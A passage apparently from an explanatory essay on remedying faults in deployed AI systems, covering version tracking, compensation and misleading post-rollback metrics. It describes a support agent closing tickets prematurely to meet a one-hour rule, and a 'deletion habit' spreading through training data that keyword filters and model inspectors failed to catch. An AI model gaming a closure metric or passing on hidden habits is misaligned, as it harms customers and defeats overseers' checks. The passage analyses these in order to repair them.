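Tracking makes repair possible, though it does not prevent harm. Each message, payment, note and training example should carry the number of the version that produced it, and the log should record where it went. The subliminal learning experiments give good reason to remove suspect data by origin. Dang and colleagues found that neither a keyword filter nor a language model inspecting the examples stopped the deletion habit from spreading. With version numbers, developers can remove everything the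 faulty version wrote, whether or not it looks suspicious. However, copying often strips these labels, especially once the data reach another company.

Of the three, only compensation helps people whom a fault has already harmed. It works best for lost money and worst for lost time or trust, and it depends on tracking to find them. The most practical order is probably to delay the few actions that could do serious permanent harm, label everything else, and prepare compensation for the most common mistakes.

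### How escaped effects mislead a reader

Escaped effects can make a correct rollback look useless. Suppose the support agent closes 2,000 tickets a day. Customers normally reopen 10% of them, but the one-hour rule raises this to 20%. If the reopenings spread evenly over the ten days after closing, the daily count falls slowly:

| Time since the rollback | Tickets reopened that day |
|---|---|
| Just before | 400 |
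| 1 day | 380 |
| 5 days | 300 |
| 10 days | 200 |

A reader who checks after one day finds a fall of only 5% and may decide that the rule was harmless or that customers have changed. Grouping the tickets by the day the agent closed them avoids this mistake. On the first day, 2% of the tickets closed just before the rollback would come back, compared with 1% of those closed just after it.

The opposite error, in which a measure recovers while the harm continues elsewhere, is harder to notice. Customers who gave up on the company no longer reopen tickets, so their departure improves the reopen rate. A partner may have trained its own support model on the agent's old replies, and that model could keep closing tickets early without affecting the company's figures. CrowdStrike's 99% counted sensors that were back online, and such a count cannot include the disruption the crashes had already caused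 at hospitals and airlines.

Leftover data can also have the same effect as a misspecified objective. A behaviour's return after a rollback is one sign that the reward still favours it, but an update trained on old outputs could bring the behaviour back even after developers have corrected the reward. This may partly explain why OpenAI's goblins came back with GPT-5.5.

Developers can separate these explanations by training two copies from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared. Both use the current reward, but only one receives the data from the suspect period. If the behaviour returns only in that copy, the data are the likely cause. If it returns in both, the reward is the most likely cause, although the fault could also be older than the checkpoint.
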